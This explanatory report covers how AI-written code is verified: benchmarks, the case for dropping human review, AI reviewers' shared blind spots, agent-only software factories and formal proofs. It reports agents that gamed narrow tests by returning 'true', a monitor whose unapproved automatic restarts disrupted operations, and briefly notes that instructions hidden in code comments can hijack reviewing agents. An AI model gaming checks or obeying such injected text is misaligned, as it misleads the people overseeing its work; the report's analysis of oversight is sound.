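One task shows how a maintainer's judgement can catch problems that tests can't. The agent has to write a helper that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution failed. Another maintainer might have merged it with a comment, and it would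 then have received a good score instead of zero.

When FrontierCode came out, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version, and Cognition had released a harder version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores on the harder version of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

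The share of Opus 5.5's changes that pass must be at least as high as its score of 45.5%, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. These scores therefore don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If passing changes earned 85% of the points on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 54% had passed.

FrontierCode's scores also come from applying the criteria, not from asking maintainers about each change. Lu and colleagues tested the criteria by trying to get bad solutions through and good ones rejected, but they don't report a blind comparison, like METR's, with maintainers' decisions. Outsiders can't easily run one, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training. The Context's *FrontierCode* adds that the benchmark measures what these maintainers want in their own projects, not code quality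 in general. It also notes that the launch results had no error bars and that a model's score can depend on the harness.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 resolved only 38.8% of attempts on a benchmark built from companies' private code, with tasks such as getting billing right and calculating taxes. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so the figure could easily be quite different for another ten.

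### What a project can write down in advance

Before an agent starts, a project can specify what the code must do, what must keep working, how fast it must run and which files the agent may change. A program can check all of that. FrontierCode suggests that a project can also write down many of its conventions, but a model then has to judge whether the code follows them.

Writing good criteria takes a long time, however. Forty hours per task makes sense for a benchmark that will test dozens of models, but not for a single change that a developer could make in an hour or two. In ordinary work, written criteria are worth the time mainly when a project can reuse them. The maintainer who refused the mixed warning code could add a rule to the project's guidelines that every line of a warning must go through the helper, and apply it to every later change. Turning refusals into rules in this way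 should leave maintainers with fewer objections to make by hand.

Experience with FrontierCode suggests that written criteria and a second review can improve on a maintainer's original decision. The people who wrote its criteria could not get everything right by relying on past decisions. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle problems in the merged code. In one case, an agent checking the tasks found a security hole that was still in the project.

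So far, projects have needed maintainers to raise objections that nobody thought of beforehand, to decide which faults are bad enough to block a change, and to decide whether the project wants the change at all. Cognition also doesn't rely on written criteria alone to choose models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* quotes Cognition's Silas Alberti as saying "we trust no eval" and reports that the company's engineers try each new model for a day of real work and ask whether they would keep the code.

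On the billing page, the right index could meet every criterion in the request and still be unwelcome. The database has to update the index whenever the company adds an invoice, so the index makes the page faster but slows invoicing a little. Once the team decides how much delay to accept, a test can enforce that limit. But somebody first has to notice the trade-off, and that may not happen until a maintainer looks at the change.

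## The case for ending human code review

Programmers miss many hidden defects, and maintainers have rejected changes that their own projects once accepted. It is reasonable to ask whether people should review agents' code at all. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that for most changes they should not. The paper synthesises existing evidence instead of reporting a new experiment, and its argument goes roughly like this:

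1. Human review gives no real assurance when an agent wrote the code.
2. Human review can't keep pace with the amount of code that agents produce.
3. Independent agents can review code at least as well as people, and more cheaply.
4. So agents should review agents' code, and people should step in only when the reviewing agents are uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Monperrus would end the rule that a person has to approve every routine fix and feature, but would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

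The case for ending human code review depends mostly on the claim about AI reviewers. Even if human review is weak and slow, dropping it makes sense only if AI reviewers catch enough of the problems people would have caught.

### Weak review can still be worth its cost

When a person writes code, a reviewer gives it a second, independent look. Monperrus thinks this fails with agents, which can produce hundreds of plausible lines with errors that reviewers can't spot by reading. Reviewers then approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus also cites a 2015 article by Microsoft engineers, "Code reviews do not find bugs".

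The finding that the 36 programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects gives some support to ending human review, but catching 39% can still be worth the money. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a silent defect and each review takes 15 minutes. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost $1,500 and catch about four defects, or roughly $385 each. That is cheap for catching a query that fails to bill customers, but expensive for catching a misplaced button on an internal page. A low average catch rate is therefore a reason to review selectively rather than to end review.

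People do find bugs when they review code in real projects, so the Microsoft paper's title can't be literally true. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* collected 865 bugs that developers had pointed out in review and fixed before the merge, after filtering out bots' comments and remarks about style. That count doesn't show how many bugs reviewers missed.

Reviewers also don't always approve agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in five projects. Nearly all the agent pull requests came from one product, Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. The agents' lower rate may reflect worse code or neglect. Of the pull requests without such an approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans', so approval was clearly more than a formality for agents in these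 projects.

### The growing queue

The complaint that people can't keep up is better supported, although much of the data comes from companies that sell a remedy. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders for a report sponsored by CodeRabbit, one such company. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%. Reviews had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

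Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites more dramatic figures from Faros AI, another vendor, which tracked 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review time rose by 441.5%. The average only about doubled, so the rise in the median probably came more from quick reviews becoming slow than from every review taking five times as long.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a milder estimate from outside the industry. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If AI wrote all of a team's pull requests and their number rose by 25%, reviewers would go through about 40% more rounds (1.25 × 1.118 = 1.40), before counting the larger size of each change.

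A long review queue is a heavy burden, but it doesn't make agents better at reviewing, and a team can reduce the burden without ending human review. Osmani recommends telling agents to make smaller changes and refusing to review anything that arrives without test output and proof that somebody ran the code.

### How well AI reviewers do on real changes

Monperrus relies largely on benchmarks that measure how well agents write code, and on 2022 and 2023 studies of AI reviewers. More recent measurements are less favorable.

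In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known defects to the pull requests that introduced them and had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best systems caught about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would badly overestimate how many defects it catches. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not decide what to merge. The best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and current models may well do better.

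This doesn't show that people are better reviewers, though. The sample includes only defects that had got into the project, so any person who reviewed the original change had missed the defect.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite bias, because its tasks come from problems that human reviewers had raised. The researchers turned each problem into a test, let a coding agent revise the code according to an AI reviewer's comments, and ran the test. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved about 40% of the tasks. The scoring is strict. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a 200-character limit removed because it was too short. Claude Code objected to the same limit but suggested a longer one, which counted as a failure.

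Together, the two benchmarks suggest that people and AI reviewers each miss a lot of what the other finds. We can't tell from them which is better. To find out, researchers would need to have people and agents separately review the same changes, then check both sets of findings against a list of defects that came from neither.

False alarms are common too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit review comments that developers had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4% of them and rejected 56.3%, often because the comments were wrong, redundant or out of scope. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 found 56 of the 136 problems that people had listed in 50 real pull requests, and made 116 comments that matched none of the listed problems.

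AI reviewers do far better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, or 5.9% if they also had to explain and fix the problem. In a batch of 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, they would catch nearly all 10 and raise three to five false alarms. Monperrus would have a strong case if real changes were this short and came with complete requirements, but the fixes that Kumar and colleagues collected had a median length of 117 lines, and a request such as "make the billing page faster" leaves most of the requirements unstated.

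More computation helps AI models review code to some extent. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer plausible but wrong changes to Django, a web framework, at high effort than at low effort.

A reviewer that edits the code can also make it worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's share of correct solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it repaired 3 of the 10 wrong solutions and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. The veto formula from the chess discussion applies here too. Claude had left few errors to fix, and GPT-5.5 repaired only three of them, so its review would have done net harm if it had broken more than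 three correct solutions.

### Shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect, and proposes running several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, and merging the code only if they all approve.

A second agent reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same defects as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of defects. If the second always misses what the first missed, they still miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

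Reality is probably somewhere in between. The table below covers 1,000 defects. In the middle row, 50 of them are undetectable by any model, perhaps because they break an unwritten rule, and each model misses another 50 at random. The last column adds a person who catches 39% of the defects that two models miss.

| Defects that no model can see | Missed by one model | Missed by two models | Missed by three models | Missed by two models and a person |
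|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 | 50 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |

If the models miss defects independently of one another, adding a third model helps more than adding a person. But if there are even 50 defects that every model misses, adding more models removes almost none of the 53 that remain, while a mediocre human reviewer removes 21. A reviewer's average catch rate therefore matters less than how many defects the reviewer catches that the others miss.

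The 39% catch rate is probably too high here, since defects that models miss may also be hard for people to catch, as the missed commands were in Anthropic's permission experiment. If a code reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion as the testers' did in that experiment, to about 15%, the middle row would end with 45 missed defects. That is still slightly fewer than with a third model, but the person's time costs much more.

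Two studies suggest that different models' mistakes overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 problems and found that the models often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting gained less than half of what it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Neither study measured code review directly.

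*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models, since the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

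An engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests, and the tools flagged 617 places. For 93.4% of those places, only one of the four tools raised a flag, and all four never flagged the same place. Osmani finds this encouraging and takes it as a reason to use several different tools, but such a small overlap is also a bad sign. If each tool independently caught 90% of defects, all four would flag about two-thirds of the defects. Four equally good, independent tools would overlap as little as these did only if each caught about 4% of the defects. That calculation assumes that every flag marked a real defect, but many flags may have been trivial or wrong. Two tools may also have flagged the same defect on different lines. In any case, the trial doesn't show that four tools together miss few defects.

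Many companies don't use an independent reviewer. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it.

### An agent that is wrong and sure of itself

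Under the proposed rule, a person sees a change only if the reviewing agents have doubts about it. Suppose the agents confidently approve 900 changes, 20 of which are defective. The person never sees those 20, so even a skilled reviewer can't catch them.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) describes a function that calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel with the times for jets and piston aircraft swapped. Claude reviewed it five times and called the swapped values correct each time. Gemini caught the error every time, so a rule that sends disagreements between models to a person would have worked here. But all four reviewers in the experiment missed a bug involving a medical coding rule in every run. Zietsman chose the bugs to expose blind spots, so the results don't show how common such errors are.

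Monperrus proposes training reviewing agents to report confidence that matches how often they are right. This would help on average, but even a perfectly calibrated agent would be wrong on one in every hundred changes it approves with 99% confidence.

The risk threshold is the sounder half of the rule, because it doesn't depend on an agent noticing its own mistake. Code that calculates reserve fuel would go to a person however sure the agents were. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules and database structure, among others, should go to an engineer who owns that area. On the billing service, a rule based on which files the agent changed would send the faulty query to a person, but one based on the description, "speed up a page", might not. Most companies don't seem to have a reliable threshold yet, since 68% of LeadDev's respondents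 said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

A threshold should also depend on who submitted the change. Monperrus warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment, and that no complete defence against this exists.

### What else review is for

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and, according to Monperrus's summary, identified three purposes besides finding defects: enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. They found that finding defects was a main motive for review but not its most reliable result.

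A review that finds nothing may still leave a second person who understands the code, which weakens the argument against human review from low catch rates. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations and up-to-date documentation on demand, more reliably than a busy colleague. He may be right about the quality of the explanations, but somebody still has to read them. Students who let an agent write their code understood it much less well than those who wrote or adapted it themselves. Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and most of them worked where people still reviewed the code. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring as substitutes.

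Review also establishes who is responsible. LeadDev asked who should answer for a change that one agent wrote, another reviewed and an automated system merged. 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. Holding the requester responsible makes sense only if they have some control over the outcome, such as the power to set the tests or delay the release.

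### Teams that have stopped reading code

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. In July 2025 it set up a three-person AI team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents soon began to cheat on narrow tests, for instance by writing code that simply returned "true".

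The team's answer was to write "scenarios", which describe what a user does and what the user should get. It keeps many of them outside the codebase, where the agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. A model then judges what fraction of the runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real ones. According to StrongDM, people still specify what they want and correct the system as a whole.

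In a scenario for the billing page, a customer who has never received a refund might look up what they owe. This would expose the faulty query without anyone reading it, if someone thought to include such a customer. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so we can't tell how well the approach works. It may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, or about $250,000 over a working year, though this covers writing the code as well as checking it.

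Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. The concern is more serious because StrongDM's products protect other companies' systems.

Others have made less absolute rules. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a setup in which code must pass automated checks and then a review by models from a different family. Only judgement calls reach Bronsdon, who no longer reads code except in truly critical software. CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. It counts the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review need human review until their record improves. This check relies on recorded defects rather than an agent's report of its own doubts.

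It is unclear how common such practices are. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June had no human reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of agent-written pull requests without a human reviewer fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written code. Any estimate depends heavily on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. If that developer reads every line of the agent's change and then merges it, the records may still list no reviewer.

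Agents are often the only reviewers of code that people write, too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests in the same projects, only agents had commented on 58% of those written by agents and 53% of those written by people.

Osmani draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same developments. Osmani argues that agents have made code easier to write but no easier to understand, so deciding whether to trust it is now the most valuable skill in software. But Osmani also thinks it is no longer practical for a person to read every line. On busy open-source projects, Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and reads the dangerous ones carefully.

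In practice this is close to what Monperrus recommends, except that Monperrus would merge routine changes on an agent's approval, while Osmani wants a person to make every merge decision and answer for it. The best way to settle the disagreement would be to compare how many defects reach customers under each rule. Few companies could do so at present, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track such defects, compared with 30% who said they track how much AI they use.

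## Judging software without reading its code

Programmers stopped reading most machine code decades ago, after FORTRAN compilers began generating it from their programs in the 1950s. Checking every instruction became impractical, so people turned to standard test suites and mathematical proofs to decide whether a compiler worked. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) uses this history to suggest that people who can't read all of an agent's code may also need other kinds of evidence. The comparison is limited because a FORTRAN compiler, unlike a coding agent, didn't have to guess what the programmer wanted and couldn't edit its own tests.

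Two recent projects relied on such evidence. In one, a person with no engineering training ran a healthcare platform that agents had written. In the other, Claude wrote proofs about 123 software libraries.

### A platform whose operator couldn't review the code

The platform helps a US healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll. Its operator could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

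The coding agent has no memory of earlier sessions, so it starts each one by rereading a rulebook and a list of unfinished work. The operator describes a feature, then approves or revises the agent's proposed approach. The agent writes the code and runs the project's tests, then a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's conversation reviews the change. The change then goes to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator can try it. Sometimes she has new agents search the whole system for problems, or asks models from several companies separately about a difficult decision. The routine reviewers are Claude models, like the agent that writes the code, so they may miss the same problems it does.

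The operator delegated most of the technical work but decided what each feature was for and when a change went live. Agents could suggest lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep. This control mattered because a bad lesson could mislead the agent in every later session. The system's design and file permissions kept agents away from production data, so protecting that data didn't depend on her attention.

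Staging worked well for checking anything the operator could see. If a scheduling page books two patients into the same slot, a person can discover that by using the page. But nobody can tell from a page whether last night's backup is usable, so for that she had to rely on reports from other software, some of which were misleading.

### Four questions to ask of any check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from the platform's failures. The last column of this table adds examples of how someone could investigate each one without reading code:

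| What went wrong | Question to ask | One way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Several backup monitors checked intermediate steps, not whether a usable backup existed | Does the check observe the outcome, or only a proxy for it? | Restore a backup on a spare machine and look up a recent appointment |
| An audit stopped running without reporting a failure | Is there evidence that the check ran? | Expect a dated report from every run, with an alarm if none arrives |
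| A report based its pass rate only on checks that returned results | Do missing results stay visible? | Compare the number of results with the number of checks |
| A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting operations | Can a wrong result trigger harmful action before anyone sees it? | List everything the monitor can do without approval |

A pass rate that leaves out crashed checks is especially misleading because it can rise as the system gets worse. Suppose a platform has 50 checks, of which 38 pass, two fail and ten crash without returning a result. The report shows 38 out of 40, or 95%, although only 76% of the checks passed. If the two failing checks also crash, the reported rate rises to 100%.

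The automatic repair did the most damage. Suppose a payroll job normally takes three hours, but a monitor restarts any job that runs for more than one hour. The payroll job will never finish. If the monitor could only send a message, the same wrong time limit would just take up a minute of somebody's time.

Adding more checks doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because someone has to judge whether each new check works. The operator needed to know what each monitor or reviewing agent had observed, but she didn't need to understand every line of code.

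### Planting a fault to test a test

The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." So her workflow included recreating particular failures and confirming that the matching tests failed. Software engineers use the same idea in mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect.

This would have been useful for the slow billing page. A programmer could ask an agent to change a copy of the query so that it leaves out all customers who have never received a refund. One of those customers would disappear from the page in staging, which confirms the fault, but the tests would still pass, so the programmer would know that the tests can't detect it. After somebody adds a customer without a refund to the test data, the tests should fail on the broken query and pass on a correct one.

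Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose someone plants 20 faults, and the tests find 16 of them along with eight that nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the tests catch 80% of both. The software then had about 8 / 0.8 = 10 real faults, of which about two remain.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because people plant faults they have thought of, and the dangerous ones are often those nobody has considered. The estimate also depends heavily on which faults they plant, since some are much harder to find than others.

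Recreating a failure is particularly useful when an agent wrote the test. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models write less accurate tests when the prompt contains incorrect code. An agent that reads the faulty billing query might write a test that expects the shorter list of customers. That test would pass as long as the fault remained, and anyone who deliberately recreated the fault would notice the test passing when it should fail.

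### How much the healthcare case can show

Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks, including lists of common security weaknesses and US health-privacy rules. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%). That is impressive for checks that grew out of incidents and reviews, although the models may have seen these public standards in training. The result also shows only that relevant checks existed, as the backup monitors did, not whether they worked.

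The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group. Ferris and Bonilla warn that the operator helped to create both the system and its safeguards, which could have made the account too favourable. They do not establish that the platform was secure, complied with the law or had fewer defects than it would have had under ordinary code review. The reported failures are more convincing than the reported successes, because a single audit that stops unnoticed shows that this can happen, although how often it happens elsewhere is unknown.

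### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Even a good test covers only the cases somebody tries, but formal verification can cover every case within stated limits. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI proves that the program satisfies it.

The billing task from the experiment with 36 programmers is small enough to show how this works. The program goes through a member's records one at a time, adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. After *k* records, the running total *T* should be

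*T*ₖ = *A*ₖ − *R*ₖ,

where *A*ₖ is the sum of the approved charges so far and *R*ₖ is the sum of the refunds. Before the first record, all three are zero, so the equation holds. If it holds after *k* records, it also holds after the next one: an approved charge raises both *T* and *A* by the same amount, a refund lowers *T* and raises *R* by the same amount, and a cancellation changes nothing. The total must therefore be right for any number of records.

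The agent's faulty version ignores refunds. When it reaches a $15 refund, *R* goes up by $15 but *T* stays the same, so the equation no longer holds. The proof then fails even if nobody thought to test a refund.

A proof checker, a fairly small program, can check every step of a proof that code is correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for AI, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

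Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration of this approach so far. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code, far more than anyone could read.

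The project built on existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Trying every six-byte input would take about nine years at a million inputs a second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. For any such input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

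This guarantee applies only to 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, not to every function in them. The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of chip designs, so they don't directly cover the different machine code that the same library would need on most laptops. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a system that behaves like the project's mathematical model of Linux.

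Errors can still occur in anything a proof takes for granted. Ten agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how fuzzing this program exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the software the program needs to run. Proofs about compiled code, like those in Anthropic's project, don't depend on the compiler being correct, but Keles points out that they still depend on accurate models of the chip and the operating system.

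A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, the billing query that drops customers runs without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would succeed unless a developer had written the rule it breaks into the test as an assertion.

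### When the specification is wrong

Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and specifies only that "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program is useless.

The obvious repair is to require that the output contain the same items as the input. But that can mean two things. For the input [3, 1, 3], three different outputs are in order:

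| Output | In order | Contains the same values | Contains each value the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a program is given three invoice amounts to sort and returns [1, 3], it has lost an invoice. Only the strictest specification rules this out. Even that one sets no time limit, so a program that takes a year to sort three numbers would satisfy it.

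The no-crash property has a similar loophole, because a library that rejects every input never crashes either. This matters when an AI can change the code as well as write the proof. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries, and a no-crash proof can't show that a patched library still does everything its users need. This problem doesn't arise for targets that needed no code changes, and Anthropic is publishing the proofs for those targets.

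Errors in specifications can be much harder to spot than an empty list. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false piece of algebra into Lean: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(*x*+2) is nine times 3^*x*. But the AI declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number makes 3^*x* equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

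The same article reports that 89.5% of another agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both are shares of all the statements, nearly a third of the translations that passed had the wrong meaning. In a study of AI-written specifications for programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it takes, but the algebra example is easy to check.

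A proof may also be about the wrong program. If a model reads the code and writes a mathematical description of it, the proof applies only to the description. Suppose the description of a billing program uses whole numbers of any size, while the real program stores cents in 32 bits. The proof will hold for every total, but the real program will fail above $21,474,836.47. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written descriptions of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Using a mechanical translator to produce the description from the code avoids much of this problem. Running the description and the program on the same inputs takes less work and can find some of the differences.

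A formal description of software can expose real bugs even when it is incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude formalise part of Anthropic's software and got 16 pull requests with fixes.

For a change like the one to the billing query, the old code can sometimes serve as the specification. The team could require the new query to return the same totals as the old one for every possible set of records. A proof of that would rule out missing customers even if no one had thought of refunds, and an ordinary timing test could confirm the speed. But the new query would also have to reproduce any mistakes in the old one.

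### Can people tell when a specification is wrong?

There is little evidence on this, but some comes from the programmers who judged AI-written assertions. An assertion about a function's result is in effect a very short specification, and the programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions.

A longer specification is more likely to contain an error. If each of ten statements has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a reviewer catches 49% of wrong statements and somebody corrects them, the chance falls only to about 23%. The programmers in that study judged assertions in Python, so specialists reading a formal specification might do better, or they might do worse because the text is harder.

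Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* is one team's account of using Claude to verify the mathematics behind VEIL, the subject of a paper the team had written. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper and found a real bug. The team never caught Claude taking a shortcut that would compromise the result. Sometimes a mistake in the trusted definitions made a theorem weaker than the paper claimed, but Claude still proved the stronger version.

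But people still had to find those mistakes, and the team found most of the issues only after building a tool to help them audit the work. Presentation mattered much more than they had expected. This is a single account without a comparison, and the team knew the mathematics unusually well because they had written the paper.

Proofs can greatly reduce how much a person has to read, but what remains may still be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents found the proofs on their own. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on some 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the chip works. At 200 lines an hour, which may be fast for such dense material,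 reading the trusted part once would take 130 hours.

People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. Few customers could say what is wrong with a formal definition of "in order", but anyone can see that an empty list is not a sorted version of [3, 1, 3]. A tool could therefore look for absurd results that a specification allows and show them to the person who wrote the request. This applies the planted-fault method to specifications. If a deliberately broken program satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. As with the original method, this reveals only the gaps that the chosen examples expose.

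### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The operator's four questions also apply to proofs. A proof is much better than a backup monitor at showing that a check ran, because anyone with the files can rerun the proof checker. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has invited outsiders to do so. Missing results are still a concern, because "239 entry points" counts only the successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, which helps outsiders see what the total leaves out.

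A proved property can still be a proxy. Never crashing is only part of what people want from a library, just as a completed backup job is only part of having a backup. It would be a mistake to rely on a proof for more than it supports, for example by automatically releasing any billing change that comes with a valid no-crash proof. Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

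The two approaches require different skills. The healthcare operator could try a page in staging and decide whether it did what she wanted, but she lacked the training to judge a formal specification. Keles makes a similar point about tests and proofs. A bug report gives a person one concrete failure to examine, while a proof covers every case and depends on definitions that few people can check.

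Proof and testing also each work where the other can't. A proof can cover every input under 64 megabytes, which no amount of testing could. But a proof about a backup program assumes that the disk works, so the practice still has to test last night's backup by restoring it. There is also no formula for whether the receptionists will find the booking page clear, so they have to try it.
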